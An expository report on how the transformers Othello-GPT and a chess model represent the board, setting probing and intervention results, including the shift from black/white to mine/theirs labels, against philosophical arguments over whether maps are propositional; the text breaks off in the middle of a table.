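# Do Transformers Trained on Othello and Chess Encode the Board as a Map or as a List of Propositions?

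## The games, the models and the question

Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on game records, which are strings such as "D3, C5". The records included no picture of a board, no rules and no hint that D3 and D4 are neighbours. Yet the researchers could work out what stood on each of the 64 squares from the numbers inside the trained model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a post that reviews the debate, calls the Othello studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form "world models", internal representations of the process that produced their training data.

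There is now strong evidence that the model encodes the board, but the form of the encoding is much less clear. A town plan and a list of addresses can hold the same information, so showing that the information is somewhere in the model does not show whether it is encoded as a map or as a list of propositions.

### Othello

Othello has two players, Black and White, who share an 8×8 board and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The columns run from A to H, left to right, and the rows from 1 to 8, top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the middle, white on D4 and E5 and black on D5 and E4.

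Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first, and every move must outflank at least one enemy disc. A player outflanks enemy discs by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of them runs from the new disc to another disc of the player's own colour. The line can run in any of the eight horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. The player then turns over every outflanked disc. A player who cannot outflank any disc forfeits the turn. Discs never change squares, and the game ends when neither player has a legal move.

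The federation's sample game begins with C4 and C3. The table carries it on for two more moves and follows what happens on D4.

| Move | Player | Discs turned over | D4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | white |
| C4 | Black | D4 | black |
| C3 | White | D4 | white |
| D3 | Black | D4 | black |
| E3 | White | D3, E4 | black |

Black plays C4, trapping D4 against the black disc on E4 and turning it black. White plays C3 and turns D4 white along the diagonal that ends at E5. Black then plays D3 and turns D4 black again down the column that ends at D5. White's last move, E3, flips D3 along the row and E4 down the column. E3 is also diagonally next to D4, but the next square on that diagonal, C5, is empty, so D4 stays black.

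The Othello game record "C4, C3, D3, E3" does not include D4 or any colours, yet the disc on D4 changes colour three times during these moves. If Black had played E6 as the third move, which was also legal, D4 would have stayed white at that point. To find out what D4 holds, one has to replay the game from the start.

It is much easier to determine whether a square is empty than to determine the colour of its disc, because a square outside the centre holds a disc if and only if it appears in the move record. Li and colleagues point out that a simple weighted sum over the moves can identify empty squares, but the full three-way state (black, white or empty) generally cannot be calculated this way. One move can recolour discs at the far end of a line, so Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, judges the state of the board much harder to calculate in Othello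 than in chess. Forfeited turns complicate the calculation further because the record lists only squares and does not mark passes.

Different orders of play can also lead to the same position, and from then on the same moves are legal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) therefore treats the game as a process that updates a state, in which the current board, the side to move and the next move determine the next board. A system that tracked the board could discard the rest of the history. It is an empirical question whether a model trained on game records does anything like this.

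### Othello-GPT

The model is a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and an internal vector of 512 numbers at each point in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have no token because they are full from the start.

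A human reader can see a column and a row in "C4". The model receives only an index into its vocabulary, and the vector for each index starts out random, so the model has to learn any relation between C4 and its neighbours from the statistics of the games.

Training works as it does for text. The model takes the moves so far and assigns a probability to each of the 60 possible next moves, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the move that actually followed more probable. Li and colleagues trained models on two separate collections of games. The "synthetic" set holds 20 million training games, with moves chosen at random from the legal ones. The "championship" set comes from two online archives of human tournament play and holds about 140,000 games, four fifths of which were used for training. Because the synthetic moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every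 legal move the same probability and every illegal move none, so a model can learn legality from these games but not strategy. Most later research uses the model trained on the synthetic set, and in this report "Othello-GPT" alone refers to that model.

Li and colleagues tested how well the models follow the rules by checking, at every move of games not used in training, whether the model's most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model and 5.17% of the time for the championship model. For an untrained copy with random parameters, which is in effect guessing, it was illegal 93.29% of the time.

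This test is lenient in one respect, because it checks only the model's first choice. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the synthetic model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stays low but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. So the model follows the rules very well, but not as well as the 0.01% figure suggests.

Twenty million games come nowhere near covering all possible games of Othello, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the model had memorised games. Black has four possible first moves, which they label C5, D6, E3 and F4 (a mirror image of the federation's labelling). They built a new training set of 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, thereby removing a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on this set still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time, though it had never received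 the missing games and so could not have looked them up. Li and colleagues caution that some positions in the missing quarter also arise from other openings. The test therefore rules out the recall of move sequences, but finding out what the model does instead requires examining its internal workings.

### Looking inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which in Othello-GPT is a list of 512 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

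Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions, and in models of this kind only from earlier moves to later ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that heads in Othello-GPT's first layer pass on which squares the players have already used. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function that mutes low values, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, which makes 2,048 for a model of this width.

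After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the latest move into 60 scores, which become the probabilities of the next move. All the information the model uses for its prediction, including any about the board, must therefore reach that one vector of 512 numbers.

Such a vector is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. The further the activations (the numbers inside the model during a run) lie along a direction, the more strongly the model encodes the fact that the direction represents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an example from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Anthropic's researchers isolated a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. This direction was active for mentions of the bridge in many languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers increased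 the activation along it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge.

Two tools do most of the work in the Othello research. The first is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train, once the model itself is finished, to read a chosen fact from the model's activations. Suppose the fact is the state of D4. The researchers run the model on many games, store the stream vector **x** after each move together with the true state of D4, and train the probe to predict the state from the vector. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

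linear probe: softmax(W**x**)

Here W has three rows of 512 weights, one row for each state that the square can have. Each row is a direction, and the product with **x** measures how far the activations lie along it. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe inserts a small layer of neurons:

nonlinear probe: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂**x**))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine facts in ways that a weighted sum cannot, such as detecting that exactly one of two conditions holds. Nanda warns that a strong enough probe could extract only the list of moves and then compute the board itself, in which case we would learn little about the model from the probe's success. Probes do read the board out of Othello-GPT with high accuracy, but which kind of probe succeeds depends on how one describes the discs.

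The second tool is the intervention, in which researchers change the model's activations during a run and check whether its output changes as predicted. In the sample game, after C4 and C3, D4 is white, and Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. Suppose researchers alter the activations so that they encode D4 as black, but leave the record of moves alone. On a board with that one change, D3 is no longer legal, because Black has nothing to outflank in that column, while B2 and F6 become legal along the diagonal. If the model's predictions shift in exactly this way, it must be using the altered activations to choose its moves. Freeborn writes that probes mainly support the claim that information about the board is present, and interventions the claim that the model's behaviour depends on it.

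Researchers have trained chess models in the same way, on written records of games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) introduced one that predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Linear probes recover the board from this model too.

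### Two candidate answers

The encoding may work like a map, whose layout carries the board's spatial relations. Kenneth Li, the first author of the original study, suggests this picture in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* with a parable about a crow that has only ever heard Othello players call out their moves, yet has laid two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill in a grid that matches the current position. Or the encoding may work like a list of propositions, separate facts such as "D4 is mine" and "E3 is empty", whose arrangement means nothing. Linear probes that test one square at a time will return one fact at a time, whatever the underlying format. They yield three directions for each of 64 squares, 192 in all, which at first sight favours the list. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear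 Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) object that such a "bag of linear directions" leaves out how the squares and their states are related. Legality in Othello depends on lines of squares, so the model has to handle the board's spatial relations somewhere, whether in the layout of the encoding or in the weights that read it.

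## What distinguishes a map from a list of propositions

Anyone can write out an Othello position as 64 short sentences, one per square, from which someone else can redraw the board. Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), accepts that something similar holds for maps in general. One could divide a map into tiny cells and state the colour of each in one extremely long sentence, from which a reader could recover the map. If this made maps propositional, every picture would be propositional too, and the question about Othello-GPT would have a trivial answer.

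Camp therefore asks about a representation's format, which is how it works, rather than its content, which is what it represents. In her account, format depends on how the parts function within a larger system: how users access and manipulate the representation, what other representations the system can produce, and how changing one part affects the content of the whole. The physical material does not matter, because the same pattern of functions can occur in ink or in electronics. So Othello-GPT could still encode the board as a map even though nothing inside it is shaped like a board.

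In a footnote, Camp says what a computer or a brain would need in order to contain a map. The representation must have the function of representing something with a spatial structure. Its elements must also actually stand in relations to one another, so that operations on those relations automatically produce matching changes in what it represents. She doesn't develop this further, since her chapter is about maps on paper. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, a post on a philosophy blog, urges caution about drawing conclusions about internal representations from public ones. People use public representations mainly to communicate, and they interpret what they read. Inside an agent, later subsystems respond to a representation mechanically. The later layers of Othello-GPT multiply and add the numbers they receive, so a person's ability to see at a glance which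 squares on a diagram are neighbours is irrelevant to the model. The arguments about maps that still apply to the model are those about what happens when part of a representation changes.

### Camp's case that maps are not propositional

Camp compares five accounts from logic and linguistics of how the parts of a proposition fit together, and finds four features that they share. The combining operation is digital, meaning that it takes a few separate items at a time, usually one or two. "D4 is white" joins one name to one predicate, the part of a sentence that ascribes a property. The operation is also universal, or nearly so, because we can ascribe a property to almost anything. "Is white" can be combined with D4, snow or a car. It is asymmetrical because the items play different roles, so "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" differ in meaning despite having the same words. Finally, it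 is recursive because its product can be combined again, as when "D4 is white" becomes part of "if D4 is white, Black can play C4". Repeated use of an asymmetrical operation gives sentences their hierarchical structure.

Camp argues that maps combine their parts differently from sentences. Placing a marker on a map always means that the item it stands for is at that location. A mapmaker can choose markers for almost anything, but can ascribe them only to locations. Camp finds it ad hoc to suppose that maps have the full generality of sentences and that mapmakers never happen to use it. She compares maps to family trees, where a fork always means shared ancestry. In both cases, the way the parts are combined already has a meaning, which limits what one can express.

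Maps are also mostly flat, meaning that they do not nest some combinations of markers inside others. If someone puts markers for Steve, a red shirt and a gun in the same place, the map represents all three as being there, and Camp could not find a way to change the meaning by combining the markers in a different order. She allows that some markers can qualify others. A health map might use hue for the most common disease in each area, saturation for its frequency and texture for the reliability of the figures, so that the texture qualifies the other two. But she attributes this to what the markers mean and sees no nesting in how the map combines them.

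Camp's main argument is about spatial relations. Suppose a map shows a post office, a park and a grocery store. The placement of the three symbols also represents that the post office is nearer to the park than to the store, though nobody added that as a separate item. Moving the post office symbol necessarily changes its spatial relations to everything else on the map. With a set of sentences, someone can correct "the post office is on Mill Road" but forget to correct "the post office is next to the park", which leaves well-formed sentences that contradict one another. Camp takes the fact that maps update automatically, while sentences can be updated only in part, as the sign that a map is a single, holistic representation and a set of sentences is many.

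She restricts the argument to maps with a clear formal structure, and she counts seating charts as very simple maps of this kind. A seating chart has a fixed set of places and a fixed set of markers, and a rule determines the meaning of the whole chart from which marker is in which place. The position diagram in an Othello book is close to a seating chart, with 64 places and two kinds of disc. Some of the hardest problems in the philosophy of maps do not arise for it. For example, Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, objects to the common idea that distances on a map are proportional to distances in the world, because a map of hilly country can be accurate even though two landmarks that are close together on paper have a steep slope between them. This objection doesn't affect the Othello diagram, because the board is flat.

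### The case that maps are predicative

Other philosophers hold that maps work much as sentences do. On Ian Pratt's 1993 analysis, which Camp describes in detail, every symbol on a map is a pair, ⟨X, (x, y)⟩. One rule, *I*, assigns a thing to the symbol X, and another, *μ*, assigns a place in the world to the coordinates (x, y). The symbol is true if and only if *I*(X) is located at *μ*(x, y). The map is true if all its symbols are true and it omits nothing of the kinds it marks. A white disc on D4 would be ⟨white disc, (4, 4)⟩, which is hard to tell apart from an entry in a list of propositions.

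Casati and Varzi, in *Parts and Places* (1999), also argue that maps can have a formal, compositional semantics, in which the content of the whole depends on the content of the parts and how they fit together. On their proposal, as Blumson explains it in *Mental Maps* (2012), colours work like predicates and map regions like names. All the regions of a single colour form one "atomic map stage", which is true if and only if the corresponding parts of the world have the property that the colour stands for and the rest of the mapped area lacks it. A map is true if and only if all its atomic stages are true, just as a conjunction is true if and only if all its conjuncts are. The opening position in Othello would have two atomic stages, one for the two white discs and one for the two black ones.

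Casati and Varzi, unlike Pratt, put spatial structure into the rules explicitly. According to Blumson's earlier paper *Maps and Meaning* (2010), they require that one map region is part of another exactly when the regions they represent are related in the same way, and that two map regions are in contact exactly when the regions they represent are. Blumson objects that these rules do not explain how people can understand infinitely many maps, since a map has infinitely many regions and a reader would have to learn what each one stands for separately. This objection also does not apply to a board, which has only 64 squares.

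Camp grants that both analyses are largely right about when a map is true, but objects that they put the spatial relations in the wrong place. In Pratt's analysis, the fact that (4, 4) and (5, 4) are neighbours belongs to the background conditions on *μ*, so writing the pairs in any order on any surface would give an equivalent representation. In Casati and Varzi's, a conjunction of stages would be just as good if the printer put the white stage and the black stage on separate sheets, and the printer could then correct one sheet without the other. Casati and Varzi can reply that separate sheets break their own rule about contact between regions. Camp answers that in that case the arrangement on the page, rather than "and", combines the stages.

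Greenberg's position is between the two. He holds that a marker's type expresses a property by an arbitrary convention, such as one given in a legend, while its location picks out an object because locations on the map correspond to locations in the world. A map therefore still attributes properties to objects, but it uses space to pick out the objects. Aguilera, in *Heterogeneous inference with maps*, similarly finds in maps a primitive form of predication, which needs only something that refers to a particular item and something that characterises it. If Greenberg and Aguilera are right, evidence that Othello-GPT attributes states to squares cannot decide between a map and a list, because both do that. The dispute is then about how the squares are related to one another in the encoding.

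### Why the language of thought comes into it

Much of this literature comes out of an argument about the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that thinking takes place in a mental language whose words combine into sentences. Jerry Fodor, who revived the idea in the 1970s, argued that it best explains why thought is systematic and productive. Thought is systematic in that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and productive in that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts.

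The rival idea, in a phrase that goes back to Frank Ramsey, is that belief is a map by which we steer. David Lewis wrote that to the extent that beliefs are such a map, they are not language-like. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson used maps as a counterexample to Fodor's argument, since maps are also systematic and productive. In Blumson's example, anyone who can understand a map with Collingwood east of Fitzroy can also understand one with Fitzroy east of Collingwood. If maps explain the systematicity and productivity of thought as well as sentences do, those features don't support a mental language in particular. In *Thinking with maps* (2007), Camp also asks whether thought could occur in maps.

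Blumson replies that maps are no real alternative, because they explain these abilities by the same means as a language. By Fodor's own description, the formulas of a mental language must have parts that can occur in many formulas. Maps meet that description because the map of Sydney is part of the map of New South Wales, of Australia and of the world. Some maps are even recursive. On a contour map, a reader who knows the height of one line and the rule that each next line is a fixed interval higher or lower can work out the height of any number of lines.

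Blumson accepts that maps resemble what they represent and that this makes them more useful than lists of coordinates. But he thinks resemblance explains why people adopt maps and is not part of their syntax or semantics. This may be the right classification in the debate about Fodor, but it doesn't tell us whether the arrangement of the representation's parts affects what Othello-GPT computes.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also distinguished maps from sentences by their parts. A sentence divides into words, but a map can be divided in endless ways, and no one set of pieces is basic. This difference doesn't help here either, because a board is already divided into squares. A board diagram is about as sentence-like as a map can be, so the two candidate formats for Othello-GPT are harder to tell apart than a road atlas and a guidebook.

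### Absent markers

Michael Rescorla has argued that one difference remains even for simple grids. Aguilera quotes his example of a small grid with markers A, B and C in some of its cells. Deleting "Jack" from "Jack is hungry" leaves something that is neither true nor false, but deleting marker A from the grid leaves a grid that still represents the world as being a certain way, now with no A in that cell. Similarly, if grey stands for mountains and a map has two grey patches with a gap between them, the gap represents an area without mountains. By contrast, "F(a)" ascribes F to *a* but leaves open whether *b* and *c* are F, just as "Portugal is mountainous" leaves open whether Spain is.

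Blumson thinks the gap conveys only indirectly that there are no mountains. A cooperative mapmaker would have coloured the area grey if there had been mountains, so we infer that there are none. Similarly, if a friend choosing between Spain and Portugal complained only that Portugal was too mountainous, we would infer that Spain was not. Rescorla anticipated this reply. He imagined two copies of the map, one with an uncoloured gap and one with the gap cut out. Without the rule about absence, he argued, both copies are true under the same conditions, so they should invite the same inferences, yet only the uncoloured gap suggests flat land. Blumson answers that the copies still differ in which regions they represent, and that this is enough to explain the different inferences.

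Camp finds the intuition about absence strong for published navigation maps and weak for casual ones. If she sketches the way to a party and marks a petrol station just before the crucial turn, nobody concludes that it is the only petrol station on the route. Some lists also show that something is absent as reliably as any map does. For example, if a name is missing from a hotel's register, that person is not staying there.

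John Kulvicki makes a further suggestion that fits Othello well. Camp reports his view that maps use families of incompatible markers, such as blue for water and green for land, and that the lack of any marker from a family is itself a value, a kind of zero. On an Othello diagram, the markers are black and white discs, and the zero value is "empty". An Othello player would surely take a blank diagram to mean 64 empty squares, although Blumson holds that blank maps convey no information.

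A trained network has no cooperative mapmaker, so Blumson's explanation has no obvious counterpart there. We can still ask what the later layers do when every marker for a square is missing.

### Three squares, stored in two ways

In Othello's opening position, row 4 has an empty square at C4, a white disc at D4 and a black disc at E4. Black moves first and can play C4, because the new disc would trap the white disc between two black ones. A program that has to work this out could store the three squares in either of the formats below.

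| | Labelled facts | Array |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for this position | "C4 is empty", "D4 is white", "E4 is black" | empty, white, black |
| What identifies a square | its label | its place in the order |
| What carries adjacency | a separate table: "D4 is directly right of C4", "E4 is directly right of D4" | the order itself |

The program that uses labelled facts finds the fact about C4, looks up C4's right-hand neighbour in the table, finds the fact about D4, and returns to the table for the next neighbour. The program that uses the array starts at the first place and moves along one place at a time. Both programs output that C4 is legal, here and in every other position where it is, so someone who saw only their answers could not tell them apart.

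Putting the facts in another order changes nothing, because the program finds them by label. But if we reorder the same markers in the array, say to white, empty, black, the array represents a different row, in which C4 is occupied and Black can no longer play there.

Shuffling the labels has the opposite effect, because only the list has labels. If we replace C4, D4 and E4 with 17, 5 and 40 in both the facts and the neighbour table, the program still works and concludes that Black can play 17. If we relabel only the facts, they no longer match the table. For example, moving each label along by one gives "D4 is empty", "E4 is white" and "C4 is black", which are well-formed but false.

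Editing the state of a single square does not distinguish the two formats. If E4 turns white, the list needs one new fact and the array needs one new entry, and both programs then correctly compute that C4 no longer traps anything in this row.

An edit to the spatial relations distinguishes the table from the array. If "D4 is directly right of C4" is changed to "E4 is directly right of C4" and the rest of the table stays the same, E4 is directly right of both C4 and D4, which is impossible in a row. This is Camp's partial update. The array cannot get into such a state, because any order of its three entries is a possible row, and moving one entry changes its relation to the other two at once.

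Camp's criterion is hard to apply to Othello because this kind of change never happens in the game. A model has to update the states of squares but never their adjacency, which changes only if researchers alter the encoding. Because adjacency is constant, a network does not need to represent it again in its activations at each move and can keep the table of neighbours in its weights. A neuron that takes a weighted sum along the directions for "C4 is empty", "D4 is white" and "E4 is black" can detect this line of squares wherever those three directions lie in activation space.

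Each format can also look like the other. Suppose we store the array in scrambled order, as black, empty, white, and instruct the program to read the second place, then the third, then the first. It will get every position right, but the places now work as labels and the reading instruction as a neighbour table, so this is a list that looks like an array. A list may also happen to have its facts in board order even though the program never uses that order. To identify the format, we need to know how the rest of the system reads the stored items, as well as what they are.

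### Five tests

These considerations yield five questions to ask of Othello-GPT. The table gives the answer that one would expect from each format.

| Test | Question | Map-like array | List of propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Do relations among the parts of the code match relations among the squares? | Yes | Not necessarily, but possible |
| Use | Does the model rely on those relations when it computes a move? | Yes | No, it has the neighbours stored elsewhere |
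| Absence | If a square has no marker, does the model treat it as empty? | Usually | Only with an added rule |
| Logic | Can the code hold "D4 is not empty" or "D4 or E4 is white"? | Only with special markers | Yes, if it has logical words |
| Recurrence | Do the same parts recur across squares and states? | Yes | Yes |

*Layout.* A representation has a structural correspondence when the relations among its parts match the relations among the things it represents. A map must have this, but a list can also have it by accident. For instance, directions for neighbouring squares might be similar merely because neighbouring discs often have the same colour. So a matching layout does not establish that an encoding is a map. A missing layout counts only against the kind of map that the researchers looked for. Greenberg sets underground railway maps aside as "quasi-topological" because they do not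 keep distances to scale, but they are no less useful for that. An encoding could likewise distort the distances between squares while preserving which squares are in line with one another, which is what matters in Othello.

*Use.* Philosophers who explain representation by structural correspondence commonly add that the system must use the correspondence. This is the only one of the five tests that distinguishes a map from a list by itself, since a model cannot use a layout it does not have. It is also the hardest to carry out. Researchers would have to alter the encoded arrangement of the squares while leaving their states alone, then check whether the model treats the squares as having different neighbours. Changing what the model encodes about D4 and watching its predictions shift would not be enough, because in the three-square example a map and a list respond to that edit in the same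 way.

Researchers could test whether absence carries meaning by erasing whatever the model encodes about D4 and seeing which moves it then predicts. If it behaves as though D4 were empty, missing information means an empty square, as on a board diagram. If it behaves as though D4 could hold anything, the erased information was more like a deleted sentence, or like the hole that Rescorla cut in his map. A list can also pass this test, as a hotel register does, and a map can fail it, as Camp's sketch of the way to the party does, so the result would be only weak evidence.

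The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the usual view that neither the negation of a map nor the disjunction of two maps is a map. Beliefs such as "if the tenor does not sing, the concert is off" are therefore hard to explain if all thought is map-like. Camp replies in part that a mapmaker can add special markers, such as stripes in two colours for "one or the other". Blumson mentions Charles Sanders Peirce's diagrams, in which circling a statement negates it and placing statements side by side joins them with "and". These two operations are enough to build all the standard connectives. Maps can also represent uncertainty without connectives. Rescorla points to robots that navigate by assigning probabilities to maps and revising them as they move, although Blumson objects that sentences could be assigned probabilities too.

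In a neural network, a marker halfway between black and white could serve the same purpose as the stripes, so both formats can represent uncertainty about a single square. Uncertainty that links two squares distinguishes the formats better. Suppose that exactly one of D4 and E4 is white, and it could be either. A code with one graded marker per square can set both markers to halfway, but it would do the same if the two discs were certain to match or were unrelated. The sentence "D4 or E4 is white, but not both" expresses the difference. If Othello-GPT had a code for such disjunctions, that would be strong evidence of propositional structure. The absence of one would show little, because the game record always determines what is on every square, so the model hardly needs disjunctions, and a list of simple facts such as "D4 is white" does not contain them either.

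*Recurrence.* Blumson borrows an example from Gareth Evans of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker might know it through twenty rules, one for each word, or through a hundred rules, one for each sentence. Both speakers understand the same sentences, but they would learn and forget them differently. A speaker who knows the language by its words and forgets a predicate loses ten sentences together, while one who knows each sentence separately can lose just one. A model could likewise encode the Othello board with 192 unrelated directions, or with 64 parts for the squares, three for the states and some way of joining them, such as the tensor product. A board diagram reuses its places and discs, and a list of sentences reuses its names and predicates. Recurrence can therefore show whether Othello-GPT has one of these or just 192 separate items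 with no common structure, but not which of the two it has.

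## What probes read out, and why "mine" and "theirs" succeed where "black" and "white" fail

Before researchers can apply these tests to Othello-GPT, they need to know which directions in its residual stream represent which square states. They use probes to look for these directions. The first linear probes mostly failed because they classified discs as black or white, which is not how the model classifies them.

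### From "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the stream vector after each of the eight layers. Their linear probes did best after the third layer, where they still got 20.4% of squares wrong. Always answering "empty" would get 52.95% wrong, but linear probes on a copy of the model with random parameters got only 26.7% to 28.9% wrong, since even a random network preserves some information about the moves it receives. Training the model on 20 million games had improved the linear readout by only about seven percentage points.

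Nonlinear probes did far better. Their error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, but stayed at about 26% on the random copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes might themselves have computed the board from a stored record of the moves. The random copy only partly controls for this, because a random network may scramble the record so badly that no small probe can use it, while a trained one may keep it in a usable form.

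Nanda shared this worry, and he was also suspicious because a transformer's layers read the stream by matrix multiplication, which makes a fact easiest to use if it has its own direction. He thought it more likely that the model encoded simpler facts linearly and that the nonlinear probe calculated the colours from them. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted the same, and that Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

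The clue came from neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. Nanda therefore trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both probes were nearly perfect, though he made the task easier by leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's positions if he swapped its "black" and "white" outputs.

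Nanda and colleagues then trained a single set of linear probes on all positions with new labels: "mine" for the discs of the player about to move, "theirs" for the opponent's discs, and "empty". Accuracy peaked at 99.6% on 1,000 held-out games, while linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in an eight-layer model they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe classified correctly.

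| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty, random network (Li and colleagues) | 73.3 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
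| Linear, mine/theirs/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The result has held up well. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* mentions that its author and several collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for mine, theirs and empty also work on models trained on Othello with altered rules and, somewhat less well, on models trained on a mixture of two games.

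### Why a weighted sum cannot recover the colour

Let *c* be the colour of the disc on a square, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let *t* be the player about to move, +1 for Black and −1 for White. The disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when *c* and *t* are equal, so we can write ownership as a product:

*m* = *c* × *t*

Here *m* is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". The table follows D4 through the sample game.

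| Moves so far | Disc on D4 | *c* | Player to move | *t* | *m* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | white | −1 | Black | +1 | −1 | theirs |
| C4 | black | +1 | White | −1 | −1 | theirs |
| C4, C3 | white | −1 | Black | +1 | −1 | theirs |
| C4, C3, D3 | black | +1 | White | −1 | −1 | theirs |
| C4, C3, D3, E3 | black | +1 | Black | +1 | +1 | mine |

The disc changes colour three times, but its label stays "theirs" each time. The label changes only after E3, the one move that doesn't flip the disc. This pattern holds in general because players can capture only discs that are "theirs", and a captured disc is then "theirs" for the opponent, who moves next. As long as turns alternate, every disc already on the board that isn't captured switches label.

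Because *t* × *t* is always 1, we can turn the equation round to get *c* = *m* × *t*. Suppose the stream encodes *m* along one direction and *t* along another. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *k*, and answer "black" when the sum is positive. To be right every time, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| *m* | *t* | Colour | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
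| +1 | +1 | black | *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 |
| −1 | −1 | black | −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0 |
| +1 | −1 | white | *a* − *b* + *k* < 0 |
| −1 | +1 | white | −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black gives 2*k* > 0, and adding the two for white gives 2*k* < 0. No weights can satisfy both. This is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of a problem that linear classifiers cannot solve.

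A nonlinear probe can solve it with just two neurons per square:

*c* = ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) − 1

If *m* and *t* are equal, one of the two ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, so *c* is +1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and *c* is −1. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues had learned something like this. The formula also explains why his two separate probes worked. When Black is always to move, *t* is fixed at +1 and colour equals ownership. When White is always to move, colour is the negative of ownership, which fits Nanda's finding that his two probes had nearly opposite directions. A single linear probe trained on both kinds of position gets contradictory examples, which cancel out.

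### What the 75% consists of

The linear colour probes score much higher than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. A simple calculation accounts for most of that score, so it doesn't mean that the probes recover part of the colour information.

After move *n*, the board has 4 + *n* discs and 60 − *n* empty squares. Averaged over the first 59 moves, 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 46.9%. Suppose a probe identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc by tossing a coin:

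0.469 + 0.531 × 0.5 = 0.734

This predicts an accuracy of 73.4%, and Nanda and colleagues measured at most 75.0%. If their probe identified every empty square, it got the colour right for 53% of discs. The same calculation gives 54% for the best probe of Hazineh and colleagues and 62% for that of Li and colleagues. A small advantage over chance is expected because, at a given stage of the game, some squares are more likely to hold one colour than the other.

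A weighted sum could get three of the four combinations of *m* and *t* right, which would raise the overall accuracy to about 87%. But training minimises the probes' average penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. If the four combinations are equally common, that penalty is lowest when the probe ignores *m* and *t* and gives each colour a probability of one half.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by experiment. Garg argues that a probe's score means little until we know how much of it simple facts about the input could produce. He calls the score achievable from such facts the floor and the score achievable from the whole input the ceiling. For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the moves, without any activations: how far the game had gone, whether a player had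 ever moved to the square, and if so, which player and how long ago. The summary describes the board as it would be if nobody ever flipped a disc.

| Labels | Floor, linear classifier | Floor, best classifier | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
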